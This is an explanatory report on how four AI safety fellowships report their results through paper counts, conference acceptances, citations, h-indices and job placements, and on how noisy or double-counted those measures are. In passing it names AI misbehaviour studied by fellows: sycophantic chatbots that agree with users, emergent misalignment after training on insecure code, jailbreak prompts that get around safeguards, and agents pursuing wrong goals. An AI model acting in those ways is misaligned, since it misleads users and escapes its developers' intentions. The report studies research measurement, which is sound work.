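# Papers, conference acceptances, citations and jobs as measures of AI safety fellowships

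## What do AI safety fellowships report as their results?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. A common way into the field is a fellowship, a fixed-length programme in which participants do research under a mentor, supervisor or project lead. Fellowships are meant to produce capable researchers and safer AI, but outsiders can hardly observe either, so the programmes mostly report results they can count: papers, conference acceptances, citations and jobs.

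### The four programmes and their audiences

MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, has run its fellowship since late 2021. The main phase lasted 12 weeks in the summer of 2026 and 10 weeks in the autumn, when MATS moved to three cohorts a year. Most fellows pursue their own project, defined with a mentor from an AI company, research institute or government body. During the 12-week phase, MATS asked fellows for a research plan and a poster presentation (MATS, 2026). The main phase's milestones do not include a finished paper. About three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. For its theory track, MATS also expects technical reports, conceptual write-ups and formal results. In autumn 2026, it added a track for people who want to found organisations.

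Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, funds fellows for four months of empirical research through its Anthropic Fellows Program. Its staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor, aiming for a public output such as a paper. Anthropic does not guarantee job offers, but it looks for applicants who would be interested in working there full-time.

LASR Labs, in London, is the programme most clearly organised around papers. Participants work full-time for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and an experienced researcher supervises each team. They spend the first week assessing possible projects and the other twelve writing and submitting a paper, which may become a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper.

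AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the four and the loosest in format. It runs online and part-time for three months. Teams form around projects that the organisers have selected in advance, each directed by a project lead. The 2026 edition had 27 projects and involved 10 hours of work a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. The intended output depends on the project. Some teams write papers, and one team in 2026 set out to start a YouTube channel.

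Funders read the figures that these programmes publish, especially when a programme depends on donations. In a comment on *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's appeal for money on the charitable crowdfunding site Manifund, the donor Lucius Bushnaq cited the camp's "past track record" as his reason for giving $5,500. Applicants see these figures in nearly every call for applications, and LASR Labs tells them that a published result will be evidence to employers that they can do research. A 2024 survey by MATS gives some support for that claim, since 38% of alumni said the programme had given them "legible career capital" in hiring rounds, meaning credentials that an outsider can check quickly.

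After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS also asked mentors what each fellow was capable of. They judged that 77% of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI lab. MATS scores applicants on their publication record too, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, its 2026 analysis of admissions data, recommended that reviewers keep doing so.

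### Preprints, conference papers, citations and the h-index

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online, usually on the arXiv server, without peer review. The authors decide when it is ready, so a count of preprints doesn't reflect any outside judgement of quality.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. A main-conference paper has passed peer review for the central programme. A workshop paper has been accepted to a smaller event alongside the conference, which has its own, usually lighter, review. UCF (2025), a university announcing its NeurIPS results, described the workshops as "a less formal setting for the exchange of ideas". The two kinds of paper are easy to confuse. UBC Computer Science (2025) announced 18 papers at NeurIPS in its headline, then explained that 14 were at the main conference and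 four were outside it. Conferences also give some accepted papers special recognition. Four of those 14 were "spotlight" papers, chosen from the top 3.3% of submissions, and a few papers at each conference earn an oral presentation, a talk in place of the usual poster.

A citation is a reference to a paper in a later work. The h-index of a set of papers is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. Four papers with 10, 6, 3 and 1 citations have an h-index of 3, because three of them have at least 3 citations but not all four have at least 4. An organisation can compute its own h-index from all the papers it regards as its output, so the result depends on which papers it includes.

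Citation counts also depend on the database, because databases cover different bodies of literature. On a single day in March 2026, Rath, a scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had 11,176 citations and an h-index of 46 on Google Scholar, but 2,822 citations and an h-index of 21 on Scopus (Rath 2026, *Research output, citations and impact*). Citation totals reported without naming the database can therefore differ by about a factor of four for the same person.

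### The headline figures and how they changed

MATS publishes the most numbers and updates them most often. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, which closed on 18 January 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an organisational h-index of 37, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security. By September 2026, its homepage listed 631 researchers, more than 220 papers, more than 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, with 75% of alumni working directly in those fields. MATS also reported results earlier, in its autumn 2025 call, and between these two dates, in its longer January 2026 guide for applicants, its autumn 2026 call and a mid-2026 version of its homepage.

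| Statement by MATS | People | Papers | Citations | h-index | Alumni in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call closing October 2025 | 450+ researchers | 115+ (on arXiv) | 5,200+ | 32 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| Call closing January 2026 | 446 fellows | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | about 80% |
| Guide, January 2026 | over 500 researchers | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 | about 80% |
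| Call closing June 2026 | 500+ researchers | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| Homepage, mid-2026 | over 527 researchers | 200+ | not given | not given | 80% |
| Homepage, September 2026 | 631 researchers | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 | 75% |

MATS has not stated its counting rules or announced any change to them, but its wording has shifted enough to make its figures hard to read as one series. For the same application round, it reported 446 "fellows" in one statement and "over 500 researchers" in another, so it seems to keep at least two tallies, and it defines neither. It described its output first as "arXiv papers", then as "papers", and then as "research publications". Its public list of outputs is broader still, and includes an essay on how to distribute wealth in a world without human labour, with no fellow named. It is unclear whether the headline total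 comes from that list.

The most puzzling result is that citations grew by more than half between the June and September figures, while the number of papers grew by about a tenth. New papers rarely collect thousands of citations within a few months, so most of the increase must come from older work. Some of it is surely the usual accumulation of citations, since the list includes influential papers on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users) and emergent misalignment (the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general). The h-index also rose, from 40 in January to 59 in September. An h-index of 40 means that at most 40 papers had more than 40 citations, and an h-index of 59 means that at least 59 papers had 59 or more. At least 19 papers must therefore have gone from 40 citations or fewer to 59 or more in eight months, or been added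 to the count during that time. Such growth is possible in a fast-growing field, but the same pattern would appear if MATS, which doesn't name its database, had switched to a different one or added older papers it had previously left out.

The jobs figures, at least, differ visibly in which alumni they cover. MATS twice limited the 80% to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which leaves out those who had had the least time to find work. At other times it gave the same 80% for "alumni" without that limit. The September figure of 75% also has no limit, so the drop may only reflect the inclusion of newer alumni, or it could equally be a real decline.

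MATS has better records than its headline statements suggest. The admissions analysis used a tracker with paper and citation counts for each fellow in cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS also surveyed its alumni and got 123 responses, with jobs and publications self-reported. The analysts warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. A smaller survey in 2024 got responses from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programmes. In that survey, 68% had published, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, which 45% had written. None of the headline statements makes clear whether its numbers came from the tracker or from these surveys.

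Anthropic reports shares of fellows instead of totals, and its wording has changed. According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), the company announced on 11 December 2025 that 40% of the first cohort had moved into full-time roles at Anthropic and 80% had published their work as papers. Anthropic's own posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts attributes the results to "previous cohorts" and gives over 40% as the share of fellows who "received a full-time offer". This is a looser measure than the share who joined, because some people turn offers down.

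By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, that over 65% had published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company. Both rates are lower than those it had reported within the previous year, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The 35% counts people who took a job, while the 40% in the posting counted people who got an offer, so a few declined offers could explain that difference. They can't explain the drop from the December announcement, which already counted people in full-time roles. But that announcement covered only the first cohort, and fellows in later cohorts may have joined at a lower rate. The publication measure changed from "produced papers" to "published work", which sounds broader, and the newer rate may include fellows who are still working on their projects.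 If the 65% applies to everyone who has taken part, at least 130 fellows have published.

Some of that work also appears in the MATS record. Anthropic's list of past projects includes a study in which AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. MATS featured the same study on its mid-2026 homepage as a joint project of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows. Both programmes can fairly claim it, so adding up the output of all fellowships would count it twice.

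LASR Labs is small enough to report on individual papers. In its call for applications for summer 2025, it wrote that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, and that workshops at NeurIPS accepted all five papers from 2024. In the call for summer 2026, it reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort, one of them as an oral presentation. The most recent call, for a cohort starting in January, lists three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop.

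LASR's results probably show progress from workshops to the main conference, though LASR changed its unit almost every time. It reported groups in 2023, papers in 2024, a percentage in 2025, and then a number on its own. If the three main-conference papers are the half that NeurIPS accepted, the spring cohort wrote six, but LASR does not give that total. It also reports that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security, without giving the number of alumni or explaining how it found out. Many alumni do safety research in PhD programmes, and LASR does not say whether the 90% includes them.

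AI Safety Camp has published the oldest and most itemised totals. They appear in *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024), a 23 December 2024 appeal for donations to the camp's eleventh edition. The appeal lists seven papers, starting with one on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. How much the camp contributed to that paper is a separate question. The appeal also claims 43 jobs for alumni, 10 new organisations and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp.

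The organisers itemised these claims, so readers can check them. The grants, listed by project and mostly by funder, add up to $1.378 million, which matches the headline figure. The founders on the list belong to exactly ten organisations. For jobs, the list has 29 positions that the camp labels as jobs, along with at least 16 founders, seven internships, four scholar places and one contract, and no obvious combination gives the headline figure of 43. Ellen adds that these are only the positions the organisers know about, so the true number may be higher. He also states that the camp considers positions at OpenAI to be net negative, although one is on the list. The people who run a programme can therefore count a hire by a leading AI company against it, whereas Anthropic presents such a hire as a success.

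Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal from January 2026, gives no newer totals. It refers to the camp's record of research, jobs and new organisations and links to lists of outputs. AI Safety Camp had published such a list, project by project, for the tenth edition. The camp also reports its totals without saying how many people have taken part. The ninth edition alone had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, and 43 jobs over many editions is a higher rate for a few hundred alumni than for a thousand or more. The organisers commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, in which Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp.

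### What each programme counts, over which group

The table gives the latest figure for each count. "None" means that the programme published the figure without explaining how it arrived at it.

| Programme | What it counts | Latest figure | Group | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Papers, citations, h-index | 220+, 19,000+, 59 (September 2026) | 631 researchers since late 2021 | None |
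| MATS | Work in AI safety or security | 75% (September 2026) | Alumni, number not given | None |
| Anthropic | Fellows with published work | over 65% (November 2026) | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | Fellows who joined the company | over 35% (November 2026) | Past cohorts, number not given | None |
| LASR Labs | Main-conference papers | 3 at NeurIPS 2025, one oral | Total number of papers not given | Names the venue, not the papers |
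| LASR Labs | Work in AI safety or security | 90% (2026) | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | None |
| AI Safety Camp | Papers | 7 named (December 2024) | All editions, participants not given | Examples only |
| AI Safety Camp | Jobs and organisations founded | 43 and 10 (December 2024) | All editions, participants not given | List by employer, known positions only |
| AI Safety Camp | Later grants | $1.4 million (December 2024) | Projects from editions 1 to 9 | Itemised by project |

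## What does each number measure, and does it describe a typical fellow?

### Papers per fellow

A programme's paper count grows with its age and intake, so it describes fellows only when divided by the number of people. MATS lists more than 220 papers and 631 researchers, or about one paper for every three people. The share of fellows who published could be higher or lower than that, because several fellows can co-author one paper and one fellow can write several. The 631 probably include the roughly 120 people in the summer 2026 cohort, who had almost no time to publish.

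The best evidence on individual fellows is a table in the 2026 analysis of MATS admissions data. Cohort numbers ending in .0 are main phases, and those ending in .1 are the extensions that followed them. Each fellow appears once, in the row for their latest phase.

| Latest phase | Fellows | With at least one publication | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 |
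| 5.1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 |

The share of fellows who had published drops from 62% in cohort 6.0 to 14% in cohort 9.0, mostly because later fellows had less time to publish. According to MATS's analysis, cohort 6.0 had about two years and cohort 9.0 about six months. The 62% is also too low for cohort 6 as a whole, because the 33 fellows who stayed for the extension, 31 of whom had published, are counted separately in the 6.1 row. Combining the two rows gives 57 of 75 fellows, or 76%. The same calculation gives 77% for cohort 7 and 59% for cohort 8. Time can't be the only factor, though, since cohort 5, the oldest in the table, reaches only 65%.

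Across the whole table, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) had a publication. This kind of average tends to make a fast-growing programme look bad, because its newest cohorts are large and have had the least time to publish. A fairer figure, which none of the four programmes reports, would be the share of each cohort that published within a fixed period, such as a year after finishing.

The table also does not define "publication", so the count may or may not include preprints and forum posts. This matters because LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication in the 2024 alumni survey. It is unclear whether a paper has to come out of the fellowship project, because the analysis describes the outcome as "post-program publications", which could include anything a fellow wrote afterwards.

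The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and written in the first person, but doesn't name its author. The writer very likely worked for MATS, because they had anonymised applications, mentor evaluations and alumni records, and made recommendations for choosing the autumn 2026 cohort. They may also have used an AI coding assistant, since they remark that one data problem had been "saved to project memory", but that is a guess. The analysis also had some data problems. The number of published fellows in cohort 9.0 is 12 in one table and 13 in another, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the same analysis, describes a software bug that silently emptied several columns of data before the analyst fixed it. Differences of a few points between cohorts therefore mean little, but the gap between 62% and 14% is too large to come from errors of that size.

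### What "accepted at NeurIPS" can mean

NeurIPS reviews proposals for workshops, but each workshop's organisers choose its papers. NeurIPS (2026) picked 102 workshops for this year from 454 valid proposals. A paper "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" has therefore met the standard set by one workshop's organisers, and these standards can differ a lot.

Announcements often blur the difference between workshop and main-conference papers. The clearest example comes from Algoverse, a company that sells research mentoring to high-school and college students and is not one of the four fellowships. In October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS, which it described as the most prestigious conference in the field, had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from seven papers a year earlier. Its list sorts the papers under headings such as "LockLLM", "Imageomics" and "Language Agents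 Workshop", and several papers appear under two headings. These look like the names of workshops, and a main-conference paper would not need such a heading. Seven months earlier, Algoverse (2025) had announced five acceptances "at ICLR 2025", all of them at workshops.

LASR Labs is more careful, but one phrase in its latest call has the same problem. It says that recent cohorts have published at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshops at all three conferences or only at ICML, though the call then gives the number of main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025. Other institutions report both numbers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, MCML (2026), announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 at the main conference and 16 at workshops.

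Even prestigious conferences accept about a quarter of the papers submitted to their main tracks. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 of nearly 20,000 submissions, according to UBC Computer Science, and the main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 24.52%, according to Fortune (2026). LASR Labs reports a higher rate, 50%, for its spring 2025 cohort, but a cohort there writes only about five papers, so a single decision moves the rate by about 20 percentage points.

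Suppose the spring 2025 cohort wrote six papers, each with the average NeurIPS acceptance chance of 24.52%. If the decisions were independent, NeurIPS would accept at least three of the six about 16% of the time, and none of them about 18% of the time. So one cohort with a 50% acceptance rate is weak evidence that its papers were better than average. The evidence would be weaker if LASR had chosen its best cohort to advertise.

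The denominator also changes between sources. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026), a recruiting email, describes as a "50% acceptance rate" what LASR Labs had reported as a share of the cohort's papers. An acceptance rate normally means accepted papers divided by submitted ones, so the two figures would differ if a team had written a paper but not submitted it.

Algoverse also shows that an outsider may learn little from even a large number of papers. Students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course, according to Futurism, and Algoverse expects them to submit work to AI conferences. Its founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed 113 papers in 2025. GHLL's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025) reports that 89 were due to appear at a single conference that week. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, objected that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers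 in a year. Some of the Algoverse papers may well be good, and many are on safety topics such as sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). But someone comparing programmes by papers "at NeurIPS" would rank Algoverse far above LASR Labs. AI tools are also making papers easier to write, and LASR now offers participants guidance on automating research workflows, so a paper from 2026 probably took less human work than one from 2022.

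### How much luck is in an acceptance?

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how often a second set of reviewers would reach a different decision. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. The sample was small, and the paper gives a range of 38% to a little over 60% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept.

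The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers that the papers had been duplicated. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other.

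An acceptance is still informative, because a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first rejected. The committees agreed less on higher honours. Six of the duplicated papers were offered an oral presentation by one committee, and in all six cases the other committee offered only a poster. Six papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to read too much into LASR's single oral.

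These remain the only direct measurements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates disagreement from the public scores of about 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang, an independent researcher, fitted a statistical model that splits each score into the paper's quality and the reviewer's noise, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. Huang also tested the method on the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the true figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimate may be too low. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained models to predict acceptance from a paper's anonymised content and also found the final decisions noisy.

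Much of this luck averages out for an institution with 94 main-conference papers, but not for a fellowship with five, and it matters even more for a fellow with one. Cortes and Lawrence reached the same conclusion about people at the start of their careers, and advised caution in judging any individual by a count of top-tier papers.

Authors can also revise and resubmit rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 online, including 427 in other venues. Fifteen had appeared at a later NeurIPS. A programme's number of acceptances therefore keeps rising for some time after a cohort ends, and it depends partly on whether fellows have the time and money to resubmit.

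A paper's chance of acceptance also varies with its topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found acceptance rates from 18.3% to 46.0% across topics. Better papers in some areas could explain some of that range, but topic still helped to predict the decision after they controlled for reviewers' scores and the year. Among papers with a score of about 5, the five most favoured topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6%, and the five least favoured 6.6%. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. Papers on chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, needed the lowest score for an even chance of acceptance. Safety researchers often study chain-of-thought, so a fellowship's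 acceptance rate could be above or below the conference average partly because of what its mentors work on.

Peer review also misses plain errors. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. Three or more reviewers had evaluated each paper.

This noise matters more because reviewers' scores in the 2014 data hardly picked out influential work. Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count about seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, so reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted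 ones.

Newer work has found similar results. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR papers by disruptiveness, a measure calculated from the citation network that is meant to capture whether a paper sends later research in a new direction. Review scores were almost unrelated to disruptiveness, and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average. For ICML 2023, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' own rankings of their submissions predicted citations better than either review scores or final decisions. A fellow's answer to "which of your papers is best?" may therefore be more informative than a list of venues, at least when the fellow has nothing to gain by slanting the answer.

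### Citations and the typical fellow

Citations accumulate with age, so earlier cohorts have much higher averages in the MATS table. The average is above 30 per fellow in each row for cohorts 5 and 6, between 10 and 19 for cohort 7, and below 9 in every later row. Multiplying each average by the number of fellows and adding the results gives about 6,800 citations for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. At about the same time, MATS reported more than 12,300 for the whole programme. If both figures use the same database and rules, over 40% of the citations are to work by fellows from before cohort 5.0, who numbered only about 160, judging by the response rate of the 2024 survey. The true share could be higher, because the 6,800 total counts a paper's citations twice if two fellows wrote it together.

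Citation counts also differ between subfields because some have many more people writing papers that could cite a new result. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, ICLR submissions on test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers) rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026. Submissions on bandits, an older topic in decision-making under uncertainty, grew by only 9% from about 70 in 2025. An early paper on test-time scaling therefore had a fast-growing pool of papers that might cite it, whatever its quality. MATS now has tracks in governance, biological risk and theory alongside its experimental work, so its citation total combines citations from fields with very different citation habits.

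The average number of citations is also a poor guide to the typical fellow. In cohort 6.0, the median fellow had one paper, and the mean number of citations was 33.0. The analysis gives no median for citations, but 16 of the 42 fellows had no tracked publication and so presumably no citations, which leaves an average of about 53 for the other 26. In cohort 9.0, 75 of the 87 fellows had published nothing, so the median number of citations was zero, although the mean was 2.2.

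A gap like this is to be expected if results are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases make up much of the total. Citations in machine learning are generally heavy-tailed. Cortes and Lawrence used a logarithmic scale because a few papers had so many citations. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* reports that, among ICML 2023 submissions, those with middling scores of 5 to 6 had the highest average citations because of just two papers.

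### What an h-index of 59 implies

MATS doesn't publish citations paper by paper, but its three totals put a limit on how evenly they can be spread. Take 220 papers, 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. The 60th most-cited paper can have at most 59 citations, since otherwise the h-index would be at least 60. The same limit applies to every paper below it. That makes 161 papers with at most 59 citations each:

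161 × 59 = 9,499

The top 59 papers must have received the rest, at least 9,501 of the 19,000 citations. So about a quarter of the papers account for at least half of the total.

The same figures give a mean of about 86 citations per paper (19,000 / 220). The typical (median) paper has at most 59, because it ranks around 110th by citations, well below the 59th.

Both results are approximate because MATS rounds its totals down to "more than 220" papers and "over 19,000" citations. The top 59 papers' minimum share of citations would be 47% if there were 229 papers, and 52% if there were 19,900 citations. The real share is probably much higher, because the minimum assumes that each of the other 161 papers has exactly 59 citations, and some of them came out only this year.

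The h-index doesn't measure how far the most successful papers stand out. If the top MATS paper gained another 5,000 citations, the programme's total would rise by about a quarter, but its h-index would stay at 59. The h-index also depends on the number of papers. A programme with 25 papers can't have an h-index above 25, however influential they are, so the measure is no use for comparing LASR Labs with MATS.

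## How much of the output is due to the fellowship?

A fellow named on a paper may have led the work or only helped with it. Either way, the paper might have appeared without the fellowship, so knowing who did the work isn't enough to determine what the programme changed.

### Dividing the credit for a paper

Under full counting, a programme gets credit for a whole paper if any author was a fellow. Under fractional counting, it gets k/n of the credit for a paper with n authors, k of whom were fellows. MATS appears to use full counting, since its summer 2026 call gives the number of papers that fellows have "co-authored".

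MATS names the authors and the fellows for each entry in its public list, so readers can count both. The table gives these counts for the papers on sycophancy, emergent misalignment and activation engineering, a way of steering a model by changing its internal activity while it runs.

| Paper | Authors | Fellows | Full count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
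| Emergent misalignment | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Activation engineering | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Total | | | 3 | 0.61 |

These three are not unusual. The first 15 entries on the list that name a fellow count as 15 papers under full counting and 4.7 under fractional counting. They are a few selected papers followed by recent ones, so they aren't a random sample. If the same ratio held for all of the roughly 220 papers, the fractional total would be about 70.

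Equal shares can be too high or too low. Meg Tong is the only listed fellow on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which has 19 authors, so Tong's equal share is one nineteenth. According to the paper's contribution statement, Tong did most of the analysis in one of the two experimental sections, helped with the other and contributed to the writing. Fourteen of the 19 authors appear only in a closing line that credits feedback, infrastructure and similar help. One nineteenth is therefore much too low for Tong, but a whole paper is too high, because Mrinank Sharma led the project and Ethan Perez supervised it.

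Splitting credit for the activation engineering paper equally among its seven authors would give the three fellows three sevenths, which is probably too much. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) credits Alexander Turner with the concept, the core features and many of the experiments. Gavin Leech wrote the main text, and Monte MacDiarmid wrote most of the main code library. None of them is a listed fellow. The three fellows ran one experiment on where to intervene in the model's input, produced qualitative results, tested other models, built infrastructure and helped write the forum post that came before the paper.

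### From a camp team to ICML

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on AI Safety Camp's list, has an unusually well-documented history. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained software agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

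The project began at the fifth AI Safety Camp, which listed Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as the team and Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey, who was on a different team at the camp, came up with the coin experiment. An ICML workshop accepted an early version. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the first preprint, proposed the formal definition and did much of the writing. ICML then accepted the paper for its main conference in 2022. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran a further experiment but joined too late for the official author list.

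Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) has five authors: Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger. The camp's fractional share is two fifths if only members of the original team count, three fifths if Sharkey is added, and four fifths if Langosco is added too. Le, one of the three original members, isn't listed as an author and so doesn't increase the share under any of these rules.

In its acknowledgements, the paper thanks the camp's organisers for bringing its authors together and names the camp and Open Philanthropy as funders. The camp can therefore fairly claim to have assembled most of the team and helped to fund the work. Its claim to the final paper's formal definition is weaker, because the definition came from Krueger.

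Someone else would probably have run experiments like these eventually. Two people had the idea independently, and two of the test environments came from forum posts by other researchers in 2019 and 2020. But nobody had run them in the meantime, so the camp may well have brought the result forward by a year or more.

The camp's spreadsheet of outputs lists this project on three rows, as a paper, a pair of blog posts and a YouTube video, so counting rows would overstate the number of projects. However, its comments are more candid than anything in the MATS list. One comment, on a post from the first edition, gives the author Justin Shovelain's estimate that about a quarter of the work happened at the camp. Another is about what the camp changed. It gives Ellen's opinion that Adam Shimi, a participant in the fourth edition, would probably have written a similar number of posts anyway, because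 he was already working on the topic when he applied.

### The same people in several records

Programmes share alumni as well as papers, so adding up the alumni totals of several programmes would count many people more than once. Christopher Clay analysed 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, including 13 who had done both. LASR Labs, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic programme weren't among the nine fellowships, though Clay found nine direct moves between MATS and the camp.

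The dataset has only 218 people from MATS, less than half of the 446 fellows that MATS reported in its call closing in January 2026, and the missing fellows may have had different careers. The overlap is also likely to grow, since current participants have had no time to do another fellowship. Clay's career figures are rougher, because Clay extracted some of the data with AI tools and decided who worked in AI safety without a formal definition. Clay described the results as directional, and estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs (the companies building the most advanced models) outside the explicit safety teams. Some of them may have been heading for such jobs before their fellowship, so we can't tell from this estimate whether fellowships move people towards or away from these roles.

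Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, appears in at least three records. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* places him in the winter 2022–23 cohort and quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let the founders get to know and trust each other. He had already taken part in the sixth edition of AI Safety Camp, which counts six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. One of the six, Lucius Bushnaq, the donor who cited the camp's track record, wrote that the camp got him into the field and that he knew of no other programme that could have replaced it. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists Apollo as an outcome of a $30,103 grant awarded in July 2022.

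These claims can all be true. If Apollo needed the camp, MATS and the grant, then removing any one of them would have prevented it, so the counterfactual impact of each is the whole organisation. But a funder who added up the three claims would count Apollo three times. Credit can be divided into shares that sum to one, but counterfactual impacts need not sum to any fixed total.

### Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp

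Arb Research made the most serious attempt to estimate the effect of one of these programmes, AI Safety Camp, whose organisers commissioned the work. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the organisers could comment before publication, as could Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, who are both alumni of the camp.

Holton's team looked up the publication histories of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions of the camp. They found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or its follow-ups. The team then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have published anyway. That left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

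Arb also surveyed participants from all editions and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four of the 24 (16.7%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, Arb also calculated a pessimistic estimate, which assumes that none of the people who didn't reply had changed course. That gives 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Elsewhere in the assessment, Arb reports five "pivotal" answers, including one from Leech, who is a director of Arb, and a single answer matters in a sample this small.

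Holton judged the 7.9% figure the most reasonable and was 70% confident that the true rate was 5–10%. To estimate costs, Arb used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed about 100 participants. Arb's summary gives the cost per new researcher as $12,000, using the lowest budget and a 5% rate, and $30,000, using the highest budget and a 10% rate. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000.

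The table applies the same arithmetic to each of Arb's four observed rates.

| Evidence | Rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 a year | At $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
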